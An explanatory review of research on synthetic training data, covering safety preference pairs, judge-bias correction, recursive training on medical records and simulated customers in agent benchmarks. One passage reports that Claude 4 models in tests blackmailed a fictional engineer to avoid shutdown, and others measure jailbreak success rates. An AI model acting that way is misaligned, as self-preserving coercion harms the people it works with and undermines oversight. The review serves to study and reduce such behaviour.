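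In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the results. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful requests, and another language model picked the less harmful one, again following a random principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. People wrote 23% of the harmful requests, and a model wrote the rest after seeing a few examples.

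Both answers in each pair came from the model that would later be trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this would work better than using another model's answers, because the reward model would learn from the kind of text it later had to score.

People who tried to provoke harmful answers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because these testers were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply, while the raters who produced the older human labels were not. Still, the comparison shows that human labels can also narrow a model's answers.

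When trained too much on the new labels, the model picked up new stock phrases, adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. Rewording the principles, using all 16 of them, and recording the labelling model's degree of confidence instead of just its choice seemed to help, though the researchers judged this mostly by reading samples.

Model-written data now has a much larger role. In its 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude writes conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, rankings of possible answers, and material that teaches the constitution. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude. OpenAI also uses synthetic data, partly for safety.

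A large safety dataset can still leave out whole kinds of situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this happened largely because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats, whereas in the blackmail tests the model worked on its own and used tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the training chats led to a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

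### Borrowed answers and a model's own

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who writes the answers used in safety training. (This is not the group behind *Self-Instruct*.) They used six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned the models on 100,000 example answers, half of them from a safety dataset. They then took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety comparisons, and built preference pairs for them in seven ways. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set of pairs, using direct preference optimization.

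To measure safety, the researchers sent each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test collection, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5, the most harmful rating. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the six models.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Average attack success | Range across models |
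|---|---|---|
| Answer that people chose in SafeRLHF, and the model's own answer | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer, and the model's own answer | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer, and the model's own answer | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six small models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 4–39% |
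| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the rows that mention them. Pairs made only from a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success for all six models, and a repeat with prompts from an Anthropic dataset gave a similar pattern. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much with 100 requests. For Qwen2 7B, attack success was 27% with its own answers and 30% with the eleven-model pool. The gap between own answers and direct pairing with an outside answer is far too large to be chance.

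A cruder measure counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. The eleven-model pool matched or beat each model's own answers by that measure. Phrase matching can miss refusals with unusual wording, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, but the disagreement weakens the case against large pools. Direct pairing did worst on average by both measures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own answers than from those of stronger models or humans. Their experiment doesn't support the comparison with humans, because no version of the training used safety answers that people had written. They say that the answers in SafeRLHF came from models in the Alpaca family and that people only chose between them.

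The choice of pairs made little difference to general ability. With pairs built in the same ways from 10,000 general requests, average scores on five standard benchmarks differed by at most two points for any model. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes differed more. One Mistral model scored 37% on a test of academic and professional knowledge after training with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but it gained 11 points on a test of common misconceptions.

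Those benchmark scores come from models trained on general pairs, so they don't measure how the safety pairs affected ordinary usefulness. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Without a test on harmless requests, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognizing harm and how much from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Pairs that teach style

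Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for someone else's address. A larger model refuses in three polished sentences, and the shop's own model refuses in one clumsy sentence. If the developer marks the larger model's answer as better simply because of its source, training on the pair teaches the shop's model to write more polished refusals but nothing about privacy. But if both answers come from the shop's model, and one refuses while the other gives the address, the main difference between them is whether they protect that person's privacy.

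Direct preference optimization makes the first kind of pair easy to satisfy. For one prompt with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

Training starts with $m=0$ and a loss of 0.69. Suppose each answer has 100 tokens, and the model learns to make every token of the polished answer 1.28 times as likely and every token of the clumsy one less likely by the same factor. This raises the polished answer's log-probability by 0.25 per token, or 25 in total, and lowers the clumsy answer's by the same amount. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, $m$ is $0.1\times(25+25)=5$. The loss falls by 99%, to 0.007, though the model may have learned nothing about when to refuse. The pair's effect on further training is proportional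 to $1/(1+e^{m})$, so it also shrinks by about 99%.

The training curves fit this explanation. The loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, but fell slowly when the model wrote them itself. A simple classifier could also tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but it often confused the two answers in a pair when the model had written both.

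Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty separating the answers, and higher when it could barely separate them. In those hardest cases, the answers may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have contradicted one another. Song makes a similar point about preference data in general, that a model learns little from a perfect answer paired with nonsense or from two nearly equal answers.

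Wang and colleagues could not identify the features that the models relied on. They tried making the two answers similar in average length, removing formatting, and keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the request. Attack success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. The models might have switched to other cues each time, so "style" is still a plausible guess, but these results don't establish it as the cause.

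Direct pairing also differs from the other methods because nobody checked whether the outside answer was safer. The pair went into training with the outside answer marked as better even if GPT-4o and the small model both refused, or if the answer people had chosen was only the less harmful of two bad ones. The researchers describe versions in which a reward model chose between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own, which would help separate the effect of this missing check from that of style, but their full table of safety results doesn't include them. The fairest test of mixing is therefore the comparison between the eleven-model pool and the model's own answers, because a reward model chose in both cases. The gap there was 22% to 14%, much smaller than the headline result.

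### One source or several in ordinary fine-tuning

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found more benefit in mixing answers from several models. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on everyday questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They replaced the human answers with answers from one Llama model in some versions, and from four models by different developers in others. The models learned to imitate these answers without seeing rejected answers for comparison, and the training did not focus on safety.

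Models stayed closer to human writing when they were trained on answers from several models instead of one. The 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on unseen human answers was 8.3 before fine-tuning. It rose to 11.0 after training on one model's answers but fell to 6.9 with four models' answers and 4.3 with human answers. Training on one model's answers made its output slightly more predictable, while four models' answers made it less predictable. The range of meanings in its answers did not change significantly. Schaffelder and Gatt removed outliers before averaging perplexity, which makes the averages more stable but excludes the unusual answers that would reveal a loss of rare cases.

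The number of sources affected safety less consistently. Schaffelder and Gatt combined 40 harmful requests with 28 jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Another copy of Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers to all 1,120 combinations. The table shows the share of answers that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm.

| Source of the training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
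| No fine-tuning | 38% | 14% |
| People | 54% | 48% |
| One small model | 66% | 64% |
| Four small models | 59% | 40% |
| One medium model | – | 22% |
| Four medium models | – | 29% |
| One large model | – | 30% |
| Four large models | – | 51% |

Every kind of fine-tuning made the models easier to jailbreak, even though the questions were ordinary. Using more source models reduced this effect when the sources were small and increased it when they were medium or large.

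When Schaffelder and Gatt sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, the 8-billion-parameter model gave seriously harmful answers to 47% of them after training on human answers, compared with 4% or less after training on synthetic ones. They suggest that human text changes the model most because it is least like what the model would have written, and so erases more of its earlier safety training. The harmful answers the model gave after training on human text were often of poor quality, which would make some of them less useful to an attacker.

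They also measured self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour text it wrote, which matters because judge models often choose the answers that go into safety data. The fine-tuned models compared summaries of 100 news articles, and the score was the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average for all other summaries. The smaller model's score fell from 0.26 to 0.19 after training on answers from one source, 0.16 with four sources, and roughly zero with human answers. The larger model's scores were in the same order, but its score after training on human answers was still 0.06.

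### Why mixing helps in one study and hurts in the other

In a preference pair, which model wrote an answer can reveal whether it is the preferred one. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, a model can meet the training objective by imitating GPT-4o's style. Imitation training has no rejected answers, so it doesn't have this shortcut, and text from several models gives the trained model more variety to learn from.

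The two studies also measured different things. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, mixing sources most clearly improved the prediction of human text, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. The studies agree more about resistance to attacks than their titles suggest. The medium Llama that supplied the single-source answers was also the 70-billion-parameter model being trained, and fine-tuning on its own answers left it safer than fine-tuning on any other data. The smaller model is an exception, since fine-tuning on its own answers left it the most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

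Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different developers handle safety differently, so training on a mix of their answers sends conflicting signals. This is possible, but everyday questions rarely call for a refusal, so the conflict would have to be indirect. They also note that their four-source sets differed in model families and writing styles as well as in the number of sources, so the results can't isolate the effect of diversity.

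The evidence supports mixing sources more for general fine-tuning than for safety pairs. If safety pairs need several sources, it would make sense for each source to supply preferred and rejected answers equally often, so that style no longer predicts the label, though neither study tried this.

The training in both studies also differed greatly from a leading laboratory's. The trained models were small by current standards, and each went through a single round of training. Wang and colleagues used AdvBench's direct requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, without disguising them. Schaffelder and Gatt used jailbreaks that are closer to real attacks, but they took them from a fixed public list and tailored them to the trained models only by changing the names ChatGPT and OpenAI to Llama and Meta AI. Neither study included the separate filters, often trained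 on synthetic attacks, that developers place around a model.

### What a model's own answers leave out

Pairs of a model's own answers can teach it the boundary between safe and unsafe answers only if it sometimes gives both kinds. Suppose a new trick gets the shop's agent to reveal an address 95% of the time, and the developer samples four answers. The chance that all four reveal it is $0.95^4$, or 81%. In that case the reward model can only rank unsafe answers against each other, so this method helps least with the most effective attacks.

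Using a stronger model's answers avoids that problem but creates a mismatch, because the smaller model would rarely write such answers itself. Song describes methods that keep these answers but give less weight to those that the model in training is unlikely to produce. This reduces the mismatch, but it could also reduce the influence of unfamiliar refusals that the model needs to learn.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write roughly 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a temptation similar to those in the blackmail tests, and kept only those in which the AI resisted. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, such as to be open about its reasoning and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour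 to about 3%. Claude still wrote the answers, but they included ethical reasoning that it often left out without the instructions.

An even less obvious dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19%. These results are consistent with *More is Less*, because Claude was imitating good answers rather than learning from pairs. They suggest that a model's safety data need not be limited to what its unedited answers contain.

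Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same safety examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

### Correcting a judge model's labels

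A biased judge model can pick the wrong answer even when suitable ones are available. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a small number of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it.

For example, suppose a judge picks the longer reply in 70% of the shop's 10,000 answer pairs. People label 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the judge picks the longer reply 69% of the time, while people pick it 52% of the time. The judge overstates the preference for longer replies by 17 points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 53%.

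Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the training loss. If $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, $\hat z$ the judge's label and $z$ the human label, their version of direct preference optimization minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\left[\ell(\hat z_j)-\ell(z_j)\right]$$

The first sum covers the $N$ pairs that the judge labelled. The second covers the $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and humans, and estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the loss. The weights $w_j$ adjust for the possibility that the answers in the human-labelled pairs came from a different model. A second method in the paper estimates human preferences directly, without assuming that a single score per answer can explain them, but it needs new answers throughout training.

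In most of their tests, the researchers started with correct labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a bad judge, and then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the pairs. They trained models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model's text beat a comparison text. Where they tested two temperatures, it shows the result for the lower one.

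| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | With correction | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the lost performance in the first three rows. But random flips are easy to correct because they don't depend on an answer's length, polish or any other feature. The last row is more realistic, with a small Qwen model supplying the biased labels and a larger one standing in for the human raters. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the correction recovered about 60% of the loss. Xia and colleagues did not report results for this method using the trusted labels alone, so it is hard to tell how much the judge's labels added.

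None of the tests involved attacks, and rare attacks would be difficult for this method. If the shop's 500 human-labelled pairs came from ordinary traffic, about 25 would involve hostile or self-contradictory messages. A particular trick that appears in 0.05% of messages would have a 78% chance of being absent from the sample. The correction would then miss the judge's errors on that trick, even if the judge got it wrong every time. Adding human labels for hand-picked hostile messages would help only with tricks that someone had thought of. The labellers would also have their own preference for familiar answers, which the method treats as the truth.

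## Medical records written by models

Diseases are easier to count in a dataset than new tricks for getting an address out of the shop's agent, because diseases have standard names. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tracked which diseases disappear when models repeatedly train on medical records that other models wrote. Hospitals already use language models to draft notes, and developers train medical models on hospital notes, so some version of this loop is plausible.

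The researchers ran the loop on six kinds of data.

| Data | Model | Real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 216,307 |
| Clinical notes from several specialties | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 790 |
| Eye-clinic records of glaucoma patients | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 |
| Discharge instructions, given a patient's diagnoses and medications | GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 9,464 |
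| Reports written from chest X-rays | R2GenGPT, built on Llama 2 7B | 9,781 |
| Chest X-ray images | A small image generator | 5,534 |

Generation 0 trained on real data and then produced a synthetic set to replace it. Each later generation, up to generation 4, started again from the original model and trained only on the previous generation's synthetic set, which is the strictest form of replacement. With these restarts, as in Luo and colleagues' loop, any damage had to come through the data.

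### Which findings disappeared

By generation 4, the sampled X-ray reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. They mostly mentioned pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart, and 95% of them followed a narrow template. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. He and colleagues call this a 98.9% loss, but these counts give 98.3%. The 98.9% figure matches the reports written from X-rays, where vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94, so He and colleagues may have mixed up the two experiments.

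The clinical notes show how the loss built up.

| Generation | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 222 | 787 |

The first round removed 192 terms, more than any later round. Repeating the process increased the loss, but a large part of it occurred in the first round.

The sampling settings probably caused some of this loss. GPT-2 wrote the X-ray reports at a temperature of 0.7 and chose each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. Suppose that at some point in a report, the model has correctly learned to continue with "no" 90% of the time and "small" 10% of the time. The temperature cuts the 10% to about 4%. "No" then has 96% of the probability, so the program never writes "small", and a wording that belongs in one report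 in ten disappears in a single round.

GPT-2 also wrote these reports without any information about a patient. A model in a hospital usually works from a conversation or an image, which should bring rare conditions into the note. The R2GenGPT experiment tested this by keeping all 9,781 real X-rays in every generation and replacing only the reports. Keeping the X-rays didn't help much. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by generation 4. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for X-rays that showed a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

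A model can stop recognising unusual cases even when all the unusual inputs stay in its training data. R2GenGPT used beam search, which favours the most probable text. Suppose that, for each of 100 similar X-rays, it gives a 40% probability to a report of a fracture and 60% to a normal report. Beam search would choose the normal report all 100 times, and a model trained on those reports would learn that such X-rays are always normal.

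The figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, can't all be true in the ordinary sense of the words. According to He and colleagues, the share of real cases that the reports identified fell from 82% to 30%. They also say that generation 4 reported a pneumothorax in 95.2% of all images and classified 95.2% of all images as normal.

A likely explanation is that a program counted phrases like "no pneumothorax" as positive findings. For one of the measures, the program checked for a negative word only in the 30 characters before the name of a condition. In the common phrase "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" comes more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax". The counts for X-ray reports written without images may have a similar problem. In the real reports, 88% of those with pneumonia also had effusion, which seems too high unless the count includes reports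 that rule these conditions out. If so, all mentions of fractures vanished, including "no fracture", which would still be a loss but not quite the same as losing the fractures themselves.

The image generator showed a related pattern. Common findings such as an enlarged heart remained fairly common, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became rarer. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and the range of ages narrowed towards middle age.

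To measure practical usefulness, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients, until they were fit for use. They did not know which generation of the model had written each summary. The edits amounted to 57% of the text for a model trained on real summaries, 65% after one round of synthetic training, and an average of 88% after two and three rounds.

He et al. conclude that the documents were clinically useless after two rounds. This is their interpretation of the edits, and the physicians did not say it themselves. The output was also poor to begin with, since the physicians kept only 59% of what the model wrote after training on real summaries.

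### Why the models predicted their own text so well

He and colleagues say that the models became more confident as they got worse. Their evidence of confidence is low perplexity on the models' own output, which doesn't measure how certain a report sounds about a diagnosis or how often a model is right when it sounds certain.

In a separate run with 5,000 X-ray reports per round, the generation 4 model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 212 on real ones. A perplexity of 1.08 means that the model typically gave each next token a probability of about 93%.

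Both numbers follow from the same change in the data. Each synthetic set was more uniform than the last, so a model trained on it could put nearly all of its probability on the next word of a stock phrase, leaving little for all the other words. If half the tokens in a real note matched the stock phrases and got a probability of 95% each, the other half would need a typical probability of about 1 in 590,000 to produce the clinical notes' final perplexity of 787.

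A hospital that tested such a model only on text like its training data would therefore see the model's scores improve. This is the paper's most useful warning, and it doesn't depend on the doubtful pneumothorax counts. Testing on human-written notes from before the loop began would expose the problem.

### More words but less clinical content

The eye-clinic records lost clinical detail even as their vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 and the usual diversity measures rose. The terms that doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and terms for procedures became 62.9% less frequent. The records also increasingly lacked their standard sections. He and colleagues attribute the vocabulary growth to irrelevant, non-clinical words.

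The generation settings may help explain why vocabulary grew in the eye-clinic records and shrank in the X-ray reports. Qwen3-8B generated the eye-clinic records with a penalty for repeating words, and the researchers don't list one for the X-ray reports. Such a penalty pushes a model towards words it hasn't used yet, and many of the words that should recur in a glaucoma record are clinical terms. This is only a guess, because the model, the amount of data and the temperature also differed.

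The fall in clinical terms also needs careful interpretation because He and colleagues measured it per 1,000 words. Padding a record with irrelevant text lowers that rate even if every clinical term is still there. But padding can't explain the missing sections, so some content does seem to have been lost.

Counting the total number of terms can mislead in the opposite direction. Medical terminology in the discharge instructions appeared to increase by 240%, mostly because the documents had become much longer, while the overlap between the instructions and the patient's own information fell by 99%. The shop would learn more by checking whether a reply mentions the order the customer asked about than by counting the product names in it.

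Counting how often a rare category's label appears can miss losses within that category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding random distortions to some of the synthetic data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of highly typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The distortions had led the classifier to label other items as bags and had made real bags less recognizable. A hospital could likewise find "glaucoma" in as many records as before, even though the details that guide treatment had been lost.

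### Real data, more data and filtering

He and colleagues tested three remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per round:

- **Mixing in real data.** Fresh real reports made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each training set.
- **More synthetic data.** The synthetic set grew by 5,000 reports per round, to 25,000 by generation 4.
- **Filtering.** A program chose which reports to include, with the real share fixed at 25%.

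The filter used embeddings to measure how far each report was from the ten most similar real ones. It favoured synthetic reports close to real ones and real reports unlike the others. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of filters removing unusual cases, because it penalises unusual reports only if a model wrote them.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports at generation 4 | Distinct words in generated reports |
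|---|---|---|
| Real reports only (generation 0) | about 5.4 | 6,025 |
| Synthetic only | 212 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 | 347 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

Real data made an enormous difference to perplexity. A 25% share removed nearly all of the increase, and larger shares helped a little more.

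But mixing in real data did not enlarge the vocabulary of the generated reports, which was even smaller with 25% real data than with none. Filtering roughly doubled the vocabulary to 93 words, still under 2% of the original. So the claim in the paper's abstract that mixing and filtering effectively preserve diversity is too strong for text, at least at a 25% share of real data. The models could still predict real wording when tested on it, but they hardly ever generated it. The narrow sampling settings would produce this kind of gap, and a designer could change them without collecting more real records.

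Extra synthetic data didn't prevent the collapse. He et al. also say that it accelerated the damage, because perplexity was 347 with the extra data and 212 without it. That is weak evidence, since the standard deviation around the 212 was 209. The larger sets also kept slightly more distinct words, and 30 of the original 68 medical terms instead of 18.

For images, a 25% share of real data didn't reduce the distortion in patients' ages, while 75% reduced it by about a quarter. The balance of men and women came closest to the original with 50% real data. With 25% real data, filtering improved image quality by 40%, nearly matching the quality of an unfiltered set with 50%. He and colleagues recommend at least 50% to 75% real data but say the right share probably varies. They don't report whether masses, nodules and fractures returned to the text under any of the remedies, which would have been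 the most direct test.

### How hospital records differ from the experiment

Hospitals that use models to write new notes still keep their older, human-written records. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* describes a rapid rollout of an AI scribe, a system that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The scribe's share of consultations rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025. Even if the model wrote every word of those notes, people would still have written about 69% of the new notes. That is much closer to the experiment with 75% real data, where perplexity rose only from 5.4 to 6.2, than to the one with no real data.

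Much of the repetition in medical records predates AI scribes. According to the American Medical Association, researchers who analysed 104 million notes from 2015 to 2020 found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

Clinicians also edit the drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final text of 62,811 note sections at University of California Health. On average, clinicians deleted 3.4 sentences per section and added 2.6.

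Zhou and colleagues also found that clinicians tended to make the text more tentative. In passages that clinicians reworded, the number of expressions such as "likely" and "possible" rose from 6,990 to 10,381. But the passages also became about 43% longer, so the rate barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Clinicians made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, though the researchers' word list contained many more uncertain terms than certain ones. The editing is good evidence that records aren't raw model output, but weaker evidence that clinicians restore doubts the model left out.

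Studies of real AI scribe notes don't show a simple loss of unusual content. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. GPT-4o rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note, and notes from AI scribes scored higher than those from human scribes or clinicians working without a scribe. Note length alone can't explain the higher scores, because human scribes wrote the longest notes.

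In the study, 9% of visits with an AI scribe had a diagnostic code for depression, compared with 12% of visits with a human scribe or no scribe in the same period. Somewhat fewer patients in the AI group had a recent history of depression, and the clinicians who adopted AI scribes may have differed from the others. Depression is also common, so the study provides little evidence about rare diseases.

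*Ambient scribe in general practice* found that AI-drafted notes were longer but recorded fewer symptom variables. The scribe often failed to summarize the physical examination because the doctor hadn't described the findings aloud in enough detail. Notes can therefore omit information even if the model isn't biased toward typical cases, and a better language model wouldn't recover details the doctor didn't say aloud.

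The text models in He and colleagues' experiments are a further reason for caution, because GPT-2 is old and even Qwen3-8B is small by current standards. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rewrite millions of real hospital notes once. The rewritten notes were about as useful as the originals for predicting deaths, readmissions and broad billing categories. But scores fell by 4% to 10% for assigning detailed diagnosis codes from a set of about 8,000.

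The length of the notes seems to have caused this more than the rarity of the diseases. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote notes of over 2,000 words, it kept only 31% of the original facts. Rewriting them in chunks of about 150 words raised this to 79%, though the share of rewritten statements supported by the original note fell from 90% to 87%. Liu and colleagues also found that adding the rewritten notes to real training data helped a model assign rare codes. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones had shown no consistent benefit in the study by He and colleagues, but those images were invented, whereas each rewritten note was based on a real patient's note.

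Model-written text can also affect other models without any retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI summaries into the records of 300 real hospital stays and had seven models summarize each stay. The models' summaries became slightly but consistently worse. Equally long passages copied from human notes did little harm, even after a model reworded them, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries and not their style.

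In a second test, the researchers added an unconfirmed diagnosis to each record. The main model repeated the diagnosis in about 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's condition and 16% when it was not, almost always as a possibility. This repetition spreads a doubtful diagnosis through the record, which is the opposite of losing a rare disease. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem.

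*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) builds on He and colleagues' results and proposes that hospitals mark all AI-assisted entries and keep a separate archive of records written without generative AI. Shih acknowledges that the clinical harm is still speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale. Marking entries would still be worthwhile, because researchers could then count rare diagnoses in AI-assisted and unassisted notes and see whether any are disappearing.

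## Simulated customers who are easier than real ones

Developers often test a customer-service agent with simulated users, which are language models playing customers who want, for example, a refund or a different flight. The developers then see whether the agent can help. Simulated users cost little and can repeat the same request a hundred times. But if they are clearer or more patient than real customers, the agent's test scores will be too high, and an agent trained with them may learn habits that fail with real people.

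### A test with one right answer

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. The simulated user gets an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

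When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any required information. To pass in this case, the agent must have returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and mentioned both 54.04 and 41.64. The program doesn't check the agent's steps, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still pass.

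The check is fast and objective, but it needs every task to have exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they found no remaining ambiguities, such as an unstated payment method. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes some edge cases before testing begins. The benchmark can't include a customer who hasn't decided what they want, because no single outcome would be correct.

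Newer tests also use simulated customers. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the successor, τ²-bench, in which customers with technical problems can use some tools themselves. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to replace the simulated customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. (A different group studied clinicians' edits.) They also had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every case.

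The researchers compared the customers on four dimensions: communication style, how they gave information, how they handled uncertainty and questions, and how they reacted to errors. The table shows some of the differences between people and GPT-4o.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Includes a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
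| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one of the return tasks, the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, gave the same details in complete sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person needed eight.

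In an airline task, the agent could not match a reservation number to the trip the customer had described. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to go ahead with another change in the meantime.

Expressions of doubt were twice as common in GPT-4o's messages as in people's, so GPT-4o was not clearer in every respect. In one exchange task with unambiguous instructions, its output included speculation about whether it was cursed with bad luck. The counts are crude because they come from lists of words and phrases. The measure of reactions to errors covers every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

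The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with all four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people.

Simulated users also behave differently from people outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The human participants described their own habits and could reject tasks that didn't suit them, so they had less acting to do than those in the τ-bench study.

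### How an easier mix of customers raises the score

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds with 80% of clear requests and 40% of unclear ones. If 90% of the simulated customers are clear, its score is

$$0.9\times 80\% + 0.1\times 40\% = 76\%$$

If only 60% of real customers are clear, its success rate with them is

$$0.6\times 80\% + 0.4\times 40\% = 64\%$$

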